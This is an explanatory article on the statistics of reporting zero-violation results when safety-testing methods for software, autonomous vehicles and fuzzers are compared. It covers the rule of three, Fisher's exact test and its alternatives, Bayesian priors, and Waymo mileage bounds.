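# Statistical power and the reporting of zero-event results when safety-testing methods are compared

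## What zero violations can mean when a testing method is judged

Engineers check the safety of software by running it in many situations and counting violations, the times it breaks a safety requirement. An automated car or a language model can meet far more situations than anyone could try, so engineers use a testing method to choose or generate the ones they test. The simplest method is random sampling. Search methods use earlier results to pick situations that look more dangerous. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with an older one by counting the violations each finds in the same software. When violations are rare and tests are expensive, those counts can be very small, and one may be zero.

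### Ten runs each

Suppose testers run two methods ten times each on the same vehicle software. Method A finds a violation in three runs, and Method B finds none.

The vehicle software is the *system under test*. A *test* is one execution of it on one scenario, such as another car cutting in at a given speed and distance. A *run* is one complete application of a method from a fresh start, often with hundreds of tests, and its *budget* is the time, money or number of tests the method may use. The *oracle* is the rule for deciding whether a test ended in a violation. For example, in *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware Mini, a compact driving system, on cut-in scenarios with a budget of 2.5 hours per run. Their oracle flagged a failure whenever the time to collision fell below half a second.

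Testers repeat runs because chance strongly affects the result of each one. In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) imagine a random tester that finds its first failure on the 24th test in one run, the second test in the next, and the 274th in a third. Ten runs per method is not a low number for this field. Sorokin and colleagues made six per configuration, and when Arcuri and Briand reviewed 16 papers from 2009 that used randomized algorithms, half of the evaluations used a single run.

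A's success rate of 3 in 10 is the share of runs in which it found at least one violation before its budget ran out. It is not the car's failure rate, though the two are easy to confuse. A run with one violation among 300 tests counts the same as a run with 100 violations, and neither measures how often the car would fail on a road.

### Three questions about one result

People may use B's result of 0 violations in 10 runs to judge how safe the software is, how good B is at finding violations, or whether A is better than B. The result could mean that the software is safe or that B is bad at finding violations, and the runs alone can't show which. Even the best method would find no violations if the software had no fault, and B would find none in a dangerous car if it never reached the situations in which the software fails.

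Only outside information can show whether zero violations reflect a safe system or a weak method. That information might come from accident records or from a positive control, which is a system with a known fault that testers put through the same method. In the example, it comes from A. If A's violations are genuine, the software has a fault that B did not detect.

Much of the literature separates these questions by distinguishing between testing tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding a single example of failure (falsification) from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. A method built for falsification picks scenarios because they look dangerous, so its count of violations doesn't estimate how often the system fails in use. To estimate that, the tests have to follow the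 operational profile (the probability distribution of situations that the system meets in real use), or the analysis has to correct for the difference, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explain in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025).

Finding many faults can be very different from making a product safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would appear on average once in 5,000 years of operation. A method that found only such faults would look excellent in a comparison of counts, but repairing them all would barely change the product's safety. A method with a low count may also have found the one fault that matters.

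How much safety to infer from a test campaign that finds no violations is a practical question in security testing. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company whose fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software, was used in the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was tolerable. Individual security researchers decided when to stop, based mostly on experience.

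Researchers disagree about whether statistics can do better. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing gives little or no evidence about what remains undiscovered. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by sampling twice and counting the fish they catch both times. The paper rejects this approach for vulnerabilities because testers often cannot tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because the two samples would not be independent. *STADS* (2018), Böhme's longer treatment, uses methods from ecology to reach the opposite conclusion. It treats each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a branch of the code, as a species. If a long campaign keeps finding behaviours that it has seen only once, many remain to be discovered. If it has almost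 stopped finding them, the next input has only a small chance of revealing something new, and that chance can be used as an estimated upper limit on the chance of a first error.

Böhme's approach avoids the problem of matching crashes because it can use behaviours that tools identify automatically. But its estimate is about the next input from that fuzzer, and it applies to patients and their devices only to the extent that the fuzzer's inputs resemble those the devices will receive, including inputs from attackers.

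### Where a zero can come from

The welcome explanation for a zero is that the software has no fault of the kind under test. There are at least four others.

A method may find no violations because faults are too rare for the number of tests run. If one random scenario in 10,000 triggers a fault, ten runs of 300 random tests each have about a three in four chance of finding none between them. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about road trials, noting that when the probability of failure is very small, a small sample will generally contain no failures. A method that can find failures may also find none in a single run. Using a simple simulator and the FrenetiX motion planner, Sorokin and colleagues found between 2 and 21 confirmed failures in each of five out of six runs, but none in the other run, which had 290 tests.

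A method may also find no violations because it tests in the wrong places. Failures often occupy narrow regions of the input space. In Böhme's example, a file format begins with a fixed "magic number", and a fuzzer that never produces that number never reaches the interesting parts of the program, however long it runs. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. A search that converged in the same way on a cluster of near misses could find no failures even though a real one lay elsewhere.

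Whether a method tests in the wrong place depends on the fault, and Zhao and colleagues show how one method can outperform another on one system but not on a different one. Testers might divide all driving into 20 types of scenario and give each type 5% of the tests, while another method samples scenarios as often as they occur on the road. The software might have a single fault, confined to one type, which both methods are equally likely to hit when they test that type. If the type makes up 1% of real driving, the equal division gives it five times as many tests as the other method does. If it makes up 40%, the equal division gives it an eighth as many. So even a well-established zero for B applies only to this software with this fault, and ranking methods requires more than one system.

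A campaign can also report zero violations because its oracle missed them. Böhme notes that a fuzzer can trigger a privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains rights they should not have, and fail to recognise it because the checking tool looks for other things, such as memory errors. Any assurance from the campaign then covers only the kinds of vulnerability that the tool can recognise. Similarly, an oracle that checks only time to collision will pass a car that runs a red light on an empty road.

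Finally, the simulator may be unable to reproduce the failure. *SimFusion* reports an actual example of zero violations with a known cause. Sorokin and colleagues ran the same search on the same Autoware Mini software for the same length of time in two simulators. The detailed simulator models the laser sensors and the physics of the vehicle. The simple one gives the software the exact position of every obstacle and moves the car using a simplified model.

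| Cut-in scenarios, six runs each | Tests | Confirmed failures | Failures per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 3,675 | 0 | 0 in every run |
| Detailed simulator | 1,920 | 772 | 59 to 182 |

Sorokin and colleagues counted a failure from the simple simulator only if the detailed one confirmed it, so the zero in the simple simulator's row may reflect false alarms that disappeared on replay as well as failures that never appeared. The row alone therefore can't show that the car is very safe. A separate check in the same work suggests that the simple simulator did miss real failures. When the team replayed a sample of its passed scenarios in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in emergency-braking scenarios with Autoware Mini, and 16% failed with FrenetiX. The detailed simulator also only approximates real driving, and it may miss failures that no comparison between simulators would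 reveal.

In the example of A and B, most of these explanations can be ruled out if both methods tested the same software with the same simulator and oracle, and A's violations are genuine. The software then has a fault that the simulator can reproduce and the oracle can detect. Either B searches in the wrong places, or it could have found the fault but missed it by chance in ten runs.

### The vocabulary for separating luck from a real difference

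Statistical tests assess how easily luck alone could produce a difference like this one. They start from a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no difference, which here means that A and B have the same chance per run of finding a violation in this software. The smaller the *p-value*, the less compatible the data are with that hypothesis. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. In the example, that is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as three against none if the two methods were equally likely to find a violation. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions from small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.21. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when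 the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this one is not.

The calculation behind a p-value of 0.21 assumes that the methods are equally good, so the result does not mean there is a 21% chance that they are. Arcuri and Briand call the p-value the probability of wrongly claiming a difference, the kind of shorthand that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn against in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. That paper adds that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including the assumption that nobody chose which result to report after seeing the numbers. If the testers had tried five methods and presented only the pair with the widest gap, 0.21 would be the wrong figure.

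A large p-value also does not show that A and B are equal. Many other hypotheses fit 3 successes out of 10 for A and 0 out of 10 for B at least as well, including the hypothesis that A is far better. A *confidence interval* shows this by giving the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time if its assumptions hold. This does not mean that any single interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. After ten runs without a success, the interval for B's success rate extends from zero to somewhere between a quarter and a third, depending on the convention, so B's true rate could be close to the 30% observed for A.

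Misreadings of these terms are very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found them even among people with advanced statistical training.

A tester comparing methods A and B makes a *Type I error* by announcing a difference when they are equally good, and a *Type II error* by missing a difference that exists. For a given number of runs, reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other. Arcuri and Briand observe that scientists have traditionally cared more about avoiding Type I errors. They doubt that this suits engineers, who have to pick a method whatever the p-value is. If A and B cost the same, three successes for A and none for B are a sensible reason to use A, but weak support for a published claim that A finds more violations than B.

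*Statistical power* is the probability that a planned comparison will avoid a Type II error, meaning that it will detect a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. If A truly succeeds in 30% of runs and B in 5%, and many teams each repeat the experiment with ten runs per method, the power is the share of teams that would get a significant result. Power increases with the number of runs and the size of the true difference, so a statement of power means little unless the testers say what size of difference they wanted to detect.

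## How high the failure rate could still be after zero failures

The upper limit of a quarter to a third on Method B's success rate comes from a short calculation that works for any event that never happened in a series of trials. The calculation gives an upper limit on the method's success rate when each trial is a run, and on the system's failure rate when each trial is a single test.

### The rule of three

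Call the unknown rate p. The chance that one trial passes without the event is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all do so is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the smaller that chance becomes. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so the bound is 26%. If B's success rate were higher, ten runs without a success would happen less than 5% of the time.

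The approximation is easier to remember. The term 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(−2.996/n), and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small, so p is roughly 2.996/n, or 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) presented this *rule of three* to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Trials without an event | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
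| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The rule always gives too high a figure, badly so at six trials but hardly at all from 30 upwards. Many prompt sets for testing language models, which a later section covers, are on the scale of a few hundred trials.

The rows for 10 and 3,000 can describe the same campaign, since ten runs of 300 random tests each make 3,000 tests. Software that fails on 0.1% of random tests will fail at least once in 26% of such runs. Counting by run or by test therefore leads to the same conclusion with random sampling, but not with a search method, where each test depends on earlier ones.

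Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. One report had called its technique the method of choice, which Eypasch thought premature or even irresponsible based on a single study. He also pointed out that a small series has a higher bound because it contains less information, and that this doesn't mean its surgeons are more dangerous.

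### Two-sided intervals and small counts

Many programs and papers give a different upper limit for zero failures because they use a two-sided 95% interval. This allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025. The natural logarithm of 0.025 is −3.69, so the limit is about 3.7/n. The table in Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses the two-sided convention and gives 31% for ten trials, 3.6% for 100 and 0.37% for 1,000.

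When no events occur, the lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval is zero, so the 2.5% error allowed at that end goes unused and the upper limit is a 97.5% bound. A team that only wanted an upper bound can reasonably use 3/n. A team that would have reported a two-sided interval for any other count should use 3.7/n, and it should decide before seeing the data. Getting the bound to 1% or below takes 299 trials with no events under the one-sided convention and 368 under the two-sided one.

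Both are special cases of the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which also handles non-zero counts. If k events occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or fewer events would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. Method A's three successes in ten runs give an interval from 7% to 65%. For one-sided 95% bounds and large n, the 3 in 3/n becomes about 4.7 after one event, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. A single failure in 100 tests therefore raises the bound only from 3% to about 4.7%.

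Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, traced the rule to the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit and found that no other popular non-Bayesian method leads to it. They also corrected the mistake of treating three as a sensible upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. The rule bounds the underlying rate, but the number of events in the next sample also varies by chance. If every rate was equally plausible before testing and the first sample had no events, a second sample of the same size has about a 6% chance of containing four or more.

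### How often a working method finds nothing

If a method's true success rate is p, the same formula, (1 − p)^n, gives the chance that it will find nothing in n runs. A method that succeeds in one run out of five is usable, but it has a 0.8^6, or 26%, chance of finding nothing in six runs. About a quarter of teams that gave it six runs would therefore report that it found no violations. A team would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

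Bland does the same calculation for single tests and finds that a 90% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 100 trials requires about 229 trials. A team can do this calculation before it starts testing. If the number needed is far more than the team can run, a zero is likely, and the team will learn little about the method from it.

### Miles instead of tests

Driving doesn't divide naturally into trials, because a fleet accumulates miles continuously. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of no events in m miles is e^(−λm), from the *Poisson distribution*. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/m, which is the rule of three with miles in place of trials.

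The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. When the report came out, Google's fleet of 55 test vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

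Kalra and Paddock called this figure a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. The lower bound also depends on the confidence level. At the 50% confidence that the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence before putting cars on sale.

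Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly that distance, after putting its robotaxis into service. The company counted 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that about 50 million of those came in the last three months of that period, so the fleet has probably passed 275 million since.

However, L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, apparently none of them the Waymo's fault. One happened in August 2026, after the June count. The other two give an upper bound of 6.3 divided by 271.3 million miles, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the human figure that Kalra and Paddock used. Counting only crashes in which the Waymo was at fault would return the count to zero and lower the bound to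 1.1, but that comparison would be unfair because the human figure includes deaths that were not the driver's fault.

Even the first comparison uses mismatched units. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. National statistics for deaths per mile count the miles of both cars, while a robotaxi fleet's rate counts the whole crash against only its own miles. Waymo's published comparisons correct for this by counting crashed vehicles in both the human and robotaxi figures. They do not separate out fatal crashes, and Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles for that.

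Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the mileage supports much stronger conclusions about them. Across its five main areas, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of street. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies that about three occurred. In three of the five areas the count is zero. The bounds below follow from the company's mileage, and all rates are per million miles.

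| Area | Driverless miles | One-sided bound | Two-sided bound | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.22 |

Waymo describes the zeros in all three cities as a 100% reduction. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so zero is strong evidence that the robotaxis have fewer. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none there, so Atlanta's zero alone doesn't show that the robotaxis are safer. Austin falls between the two, and whether its bound is below the benchmark depends on whether the bound is calculated with 3 or 3.7.

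### Starting from a prior

A manager or regulator usually wants to know the probability that the failure rate is low. A confidence bound does not give this probability, but Bayesian statistics does. The analyst must start with a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the tests. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the test results to produce an updated distribution, the *posterior*.

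A beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient prior for a rate between 0 and 1. It works roughly like having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials, and after *n* more trials without an event it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). A *uniform prior*, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally plausible. The *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, and statisticians like it because the result does not depend on the scale used to express the rate.

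For B's ten runs, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 24%, close to the 26% from the rule's exact form. The Jeffreys prior gives 17%. Jovanovic and Levy (1997) showed in *A Look at the Rule of Three* that the uniform prior gives a bound of about 3/(n + 1), and Tuyl and colleagues favour that prior for zero counts. But both priors are meant to add no information, and their bounds here differ by seven percentage points.

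In road testing, the corresponding Jeffreys prior for miles replaces 2.996 with 1.92, which would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to about 176 million without any new evidence that the cars are safe. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) examines this reduction along with other ways to reduce test driving and concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify it.

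Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts who observe zero events should replace neutral priors with ones based on what they already know. The two usual neutral priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is implausible for drug reactions or car crashes. In their example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for medical scans and none had a serious reaction. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. The posterior bound was 0.11%, lower than the known risk of the old agent.

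That conclusion is surprisingly strong for a series of 167 patients. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, a series of that size would still have a 78% chance of containing no reaction. Most of the support for the conclusion comes from the fitted prior distribution, which gives about an 89% probability that the new agent is safer before any patient is treated. The data raise that probability to 96%. A reader who doesn't share the prior has little reason to accept the bound.

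Their warning about worst-case figures is harder to dismiss. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Using the posterior average instead, with a prior based on expert advice, put it at 5.3%. The rule of three was not cautious here, because overestimating false alarms made the disorder look less likely.

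Bounds also become too pessimistic when people combine them, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises as an objection to the rule of three. Suppose testers run 100 tests in each of ten equally common types of scenario and see no failures. Each type has a bound of 3%, so averaging the bounds gives 3% overall. Pooling the 1,000 tests gives a bound of 0.3%, because all ten types are very unlikely to have failure rates as high as 3% at once.

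### Asking for less than a full prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is meant to make use of prior knowledge without requiring a complete prior distribution. The assessor only needs to make a limited statement, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate meets some target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked this out for cars. They proved that the least favourable prior puts all its weight on just two rates. After zero failures, one is the target itself, ε, and the other lies just above p, the bound that the assessor wants to claim. If θ is the prior confidence that the car meets the target, the clean miles needed for 95% posterior confidence come to

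n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Their target was a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the claim to demonstrate was only that the car is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The formula gives 273 million for an assessor who starts at even odds, and zero for one who starts at 95%, because that assessor already has the required confidence.

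So the method is conservative about everything except θ. The 2019 paper suggests that θ could come from simulation or from verifying a simple backup system that stops the car safely without relying on machine learning. Such evidence may be good, but it has to support 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and the road miles do little to check that. The method at least reduces the argument to one number that a regulator can challenge. It also cannot support a claim stronger than the target, however many miles the car drives without a failure.

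Later work applies the approach to fleets already in service. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which a company limits the risk early on and safe operation at each stage gradually strengthens the predictions for the next.

### What all these bounds assume

Every formula above assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred tests of nearly the same cut-in contain far less information than 300 unrelated tests, so the bound these formulas give will be too low. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case by adding a second unknown, the chance that a failure follows a failure. A later section covers how to count dependent tests.

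The formulas also assume a constant rate, but developers keep changing the software, and Waymo's total covers years of driving. If a new version had driven only 10 million fatality-free miles, those miles alone would bound its fatality rate at 30 per 100 million. Counting the older miles as well requires an argument that the update did not make the car worse, which recent extensions of conservative Bayesian inference include as an explicit assumption. The same difficulty can arise after a failure, because developers will normally fix the fault and the earlier miles then come from an outdated version of the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues defend the constant rate only as a first approximation, for example where a stable backup system determines overall safety while the rest of the software changes.

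Finally, the tests have to come from the population the claim describes. Waymo's comparisons cover surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, so they can't bound the failure rate on a motorway in a blizzard. The mismatch can be much larger in simulation. In the SimFusion experiment, the simple simulator produced no failures in 3,675 tests, which gives an upper bound of 0.08% by the rule of three, yet 40% of the tests in the detailed simulator failed.

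## Testing for a difference when one method found few violations or none

An upper bound describes one method or one system, so testers comparing two methods need to test the difference between them directly. Comparing their separate intervals can mislead. If method A succeeds in five runs out of ten and method B in none, the two-sided 95% intervals are 19% to 81% for A and 0% to 31% for B. The intervals overlap, yet two equally good methods would rarely differ this much by chance.

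### Fisher's exact test by hand

Fisher's exact test works by counting arrangements. In the running example, there were three successes among 20 runs, all of them A's. If the methods are equally good, the successes were just as likely to fall on any three of the 20 runs as on any other three. There are 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 ways to choose three runs from 20, and they divide between the methods like this:

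| Successes for A | Successes for B | Arrangements | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 120 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 450 | 39.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 450 | 39.5% |
| 0 | 3 | 120 | 10.5% |

The chance that A gets all three is 10.5%, which is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided p-value also includes the chance that B gets all three, giving 0.21. The two-sided p-value is right for most comparisons, because a team would also have reported a difference if B had got all three.

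There is only one sensible way to calculate a two-sided p-value when both methods have the same number of runs, but there are several when the numbers differ, and these can give different results. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, compare 8 successes in 14 trials with 1 in 7. Doubling the one-sided p-value gives 0.157, adding the probabilities of every split no more probable than the observed one gives 0.159, and a third valid method gives 0.087. By default, the statistics programs R and SAS print a p-value from one method beside a confidence interval from another, so a result can be significant by the p-value but not by the confidence interval, or the reverse.

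### The fewest successes that can ever be significant

When B has no successes, the split is already as lopsided as it can be for that total. The p-value then depends only on the number of runs and the number of A's successes. For k successes in n runs against none in n, it is

p = 2 × [n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)] / [2n(2n − 1)…(2n − k + 1)]

Testers can therefore work out before an experiment how many successes A would need against a zero to get a p-value below 0.05.

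| Runs per method | Fewest successes needed | p-value with that many | p-value with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | impossible | 0.10 at best | – |
| 4 | 4 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.048 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.024 | 0.052 |

With three runs each, Fisher's test can't distinguish a method that always succeeds from one that never does. With six runs each, the number used in the SimFusion experiment, A must succeed in five for the test to detect a difference from a method that never succeeds. The required number of successes rises slowly as runs are added, so the required success rate falls from 83% at six runs to 20% at 30.

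Adding very few runs can even lower the chance of a significant result. In Fay and Hunsberger's example, methods A and B get four runs each, and only four successes against none is significant. If B gets a fifth run, A still has to succeed in all four of its runs, but B now has to fail five times instead of four. That is less likely unless B's probability of success is zero.

The required count reaches six at 25 runs per method and stays there however many more runs are added. If the methods do not differ and successes are rare among many runs, each success is about equally likely to come from either method, independently of the others. The chance that all k successes come from the same method is then approximately 2 × ½^k, which is 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six, so five are too few to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

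The same limit applies to individual tests if they are independent, as in random sampling. If 3,000 tests of one software version find no violations, the difference is significant only if 3,000 tests of another version find at least six. The limit does not apply to violations that a search method finds within one run, because a search that has found one violation often then finds many similar ones.

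### Unequal budgets

If one method ran more tests, the null hypothesis no longer gives each method an equal chance of finding a given violation. Suppose A ran three times as many tests as B and found all k violations. If the methods are equally good, each violation had a three in four chance of coming from A, so the probability that all of them did is (¾)^k. This one-sided p-value is 0.056 for ten violations and first drops below 0.05 at eleven. Doubling it for a two-sided test raises the requirement to 13.

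If B had three times A's budget and found nothing, A needs fewer violations to show a difference than it would with equal budgets. If both methods found violations at the same rate, each violation would have a one in four chance of being found by A, so three violations, all found by A, are enough for a two-sided p-value of 0.03.

Testers have to decide whether to measure the budget in hours or in tests before they can apply either figure. In the SimFusion experiment, both simulators ran for the same length of time, but the simple one completed nearly twice as many tests, so their budgets were equal only when measured in hours. Hours are the better unit for a team that pays for computing time, and tests are better for studying how well a method chooses them.

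### Comparing more than two methods

Researchers who compare five methods in pairs make ten comparisons. Arcuri and Briand point out that if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one could be as high as 40%. To reduce this risk, the *Bonferroni adjustment* divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005 here. If one method had no successes in ten runs, another method would then need seven successes instead of five for the difference to be significant.

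Arcuri and Briand advise against the adjustment. They worry that it may lead researchers to leave out methods that did badly, since fewer comparisons mean a less strict threshold. They recommend reporting every p-value instead, so that readers can apply an adjustment if they want one. This works only if researchers report every comparison, including the uninteresting ones.

### Tests with more power than Fisher's

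Fisher's test treats the total number of successes as fixed. In the example, it covers only experiments in which exactly three of the 20 runs succeeded. But the testers fixed only the number of runs per method, at ten, so the total could have been anything from zero to 20.

*Unconditional tests* allow for this. Suppose each method is run three times, and A succeeds every time while B never does. If both methods have the same success rate p, the chance of that result is p³(1 − p)³, which is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/64. Doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.031, so an unconditional test can reject equality at the 0.05 level, while Fisher's test, with a p-value of 0.10, cannot.

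With more runs, an unconditional test also needs a rule for deciding which results are at least as extreme as the observed one. The test adds up the probabilities of those results, and its p-value is the highest total that any shared success rate could produce. George Barnard proposed this approach in the 1940s, and statisticians have since suggested many rules. Barnard's own rule is slow to compute, so software often ranks results by the difference in success rates divided by its estimated standard error. Boschloo's test ranks them by their p-value from Fisher's test, and its p-value is never larger than Fisher's.

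A simpler modification is the *mid-p value*, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Against a zero, this halves Fisher's p-value exactly, because no split with the same total is more lopsided. For ten runs per method, the two-sided p-values are:

| Test | 3 against 0 | 4 against 0 | 5 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.21 | 0.087 | 0.033 |
| Fisher with mid-p | 0.11 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
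| Boschloo | 0.12 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Unconditional, ranked by standardised difference | 0.088 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The alternatives lower the requirement from five successes to four. None of them makes three against zero significant.

Part of the gain comes from Fisher's test being stricter than the threshold requires. Small samples allow only a few possible p-values, so the largest one that counts as significant can be well below the threshold. With ten runs per method and a threshold of 5%, Fisher's test wrongly finds a difference in at most 1.3% of experiments where the methods are equally good. Boschloo's test does so in at most 4.2%, which is still within the 5% limit.

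Statisticians have argued about this choice for decades. According to Fay and Hunsberger, the statistician Frank Yates thought that the extra power came mostly from relying on a fixed threshold. He saw no harm in taking the total number of successes as given, because it carries very little information about which method is better. Barnard came to agree with him. Yates's argument is strong when the p-value is read as a measure of evidence, but weaker when researchers comparing testing methods will declare one better at the 0.05 level, because the fixed threshold is then part of the procedure.

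Fay and Hunsberger recommend unconditional tests when power matters and Fisher's test when fast calculation matters. They accept mid-p values when a strict guarantee on false alarms isn't vital. In one large set of calculations they cite, the mid-p versions typically kept the false-alarm rate at or below 5% in 90% to 95% of the situations examined.

Some unconditional tests behave oddly. In one example, 5 successes in 9 trials against 7 in 7 gives a p-value of 0.0496, but adding an eighth trial to the second group makes the result non-significant whether that trial succeeds or fails. Testers should also choose the test before they see the results, because at four successes against none, whether the difference is significant depends entirely on which test they use.

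### An interval for the difference

A confidence interval for the difference in success rates is more informative than any of these p-values. Fay and Hunsberger recommend pairing Fisher's test with the *melded interval*, which combines the separate uncertainty about each rate into a range for the difference. With three successes in ten for A and none in ten for B, A's observed rate is 30 percentage points higher, and the melded interval runs from about −11 to +65 percentage points.

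The upper end of the interval is the same as the upper limit for A's own rate, because B's rate could be zero. The lower end is negative because A may have been lucky and B unlucky. The interval shows that the data are compatible with B being slightly better, with no difference, and with A being far better. Reporting only "p = 0.21" would not show that A could be far better.

### Comparing violations per run

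Fisher's test uses only whether each run succeeded or failed. For results measured on a scale, such as violations per run, Arcuri and Briand recommend the *Mann-Whitney U-test*. It ranks the runs from both methods together and checks whether one method's runs tend to rank higher.

This can help a lot when both methods usually find something. Suppose A finds between 20 and 30 violations in each of ten runs and B finds between one and five. Every run of both methods finds at least one violation, so Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1. The U-test gives about 0.00001, because all of A's runs rank above all of B's.

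A rank test does not help when B found nothing. In the example, seven of A's runs and all ten of B's have zero violations, so these 17 runs share the same rank. A's other three runs take the top three places whether they contain one violation each or 100. The result therefore depends only on how likely it is that all three would belong to A by chance, which is the same probability that Fisher's test calculates. The exact p-value is 0.21 for both tests.

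When there are ties, many programs use a normal approximation instead of the exact calculation. Here the approximation gives about 0.08. A reader who compares this with Fisher's 0.21 from the same data could easily conclude that the rank test found stronger evidence. A paper that uses a rank test on data full of zeros should therefore say how it calculated the p-value.

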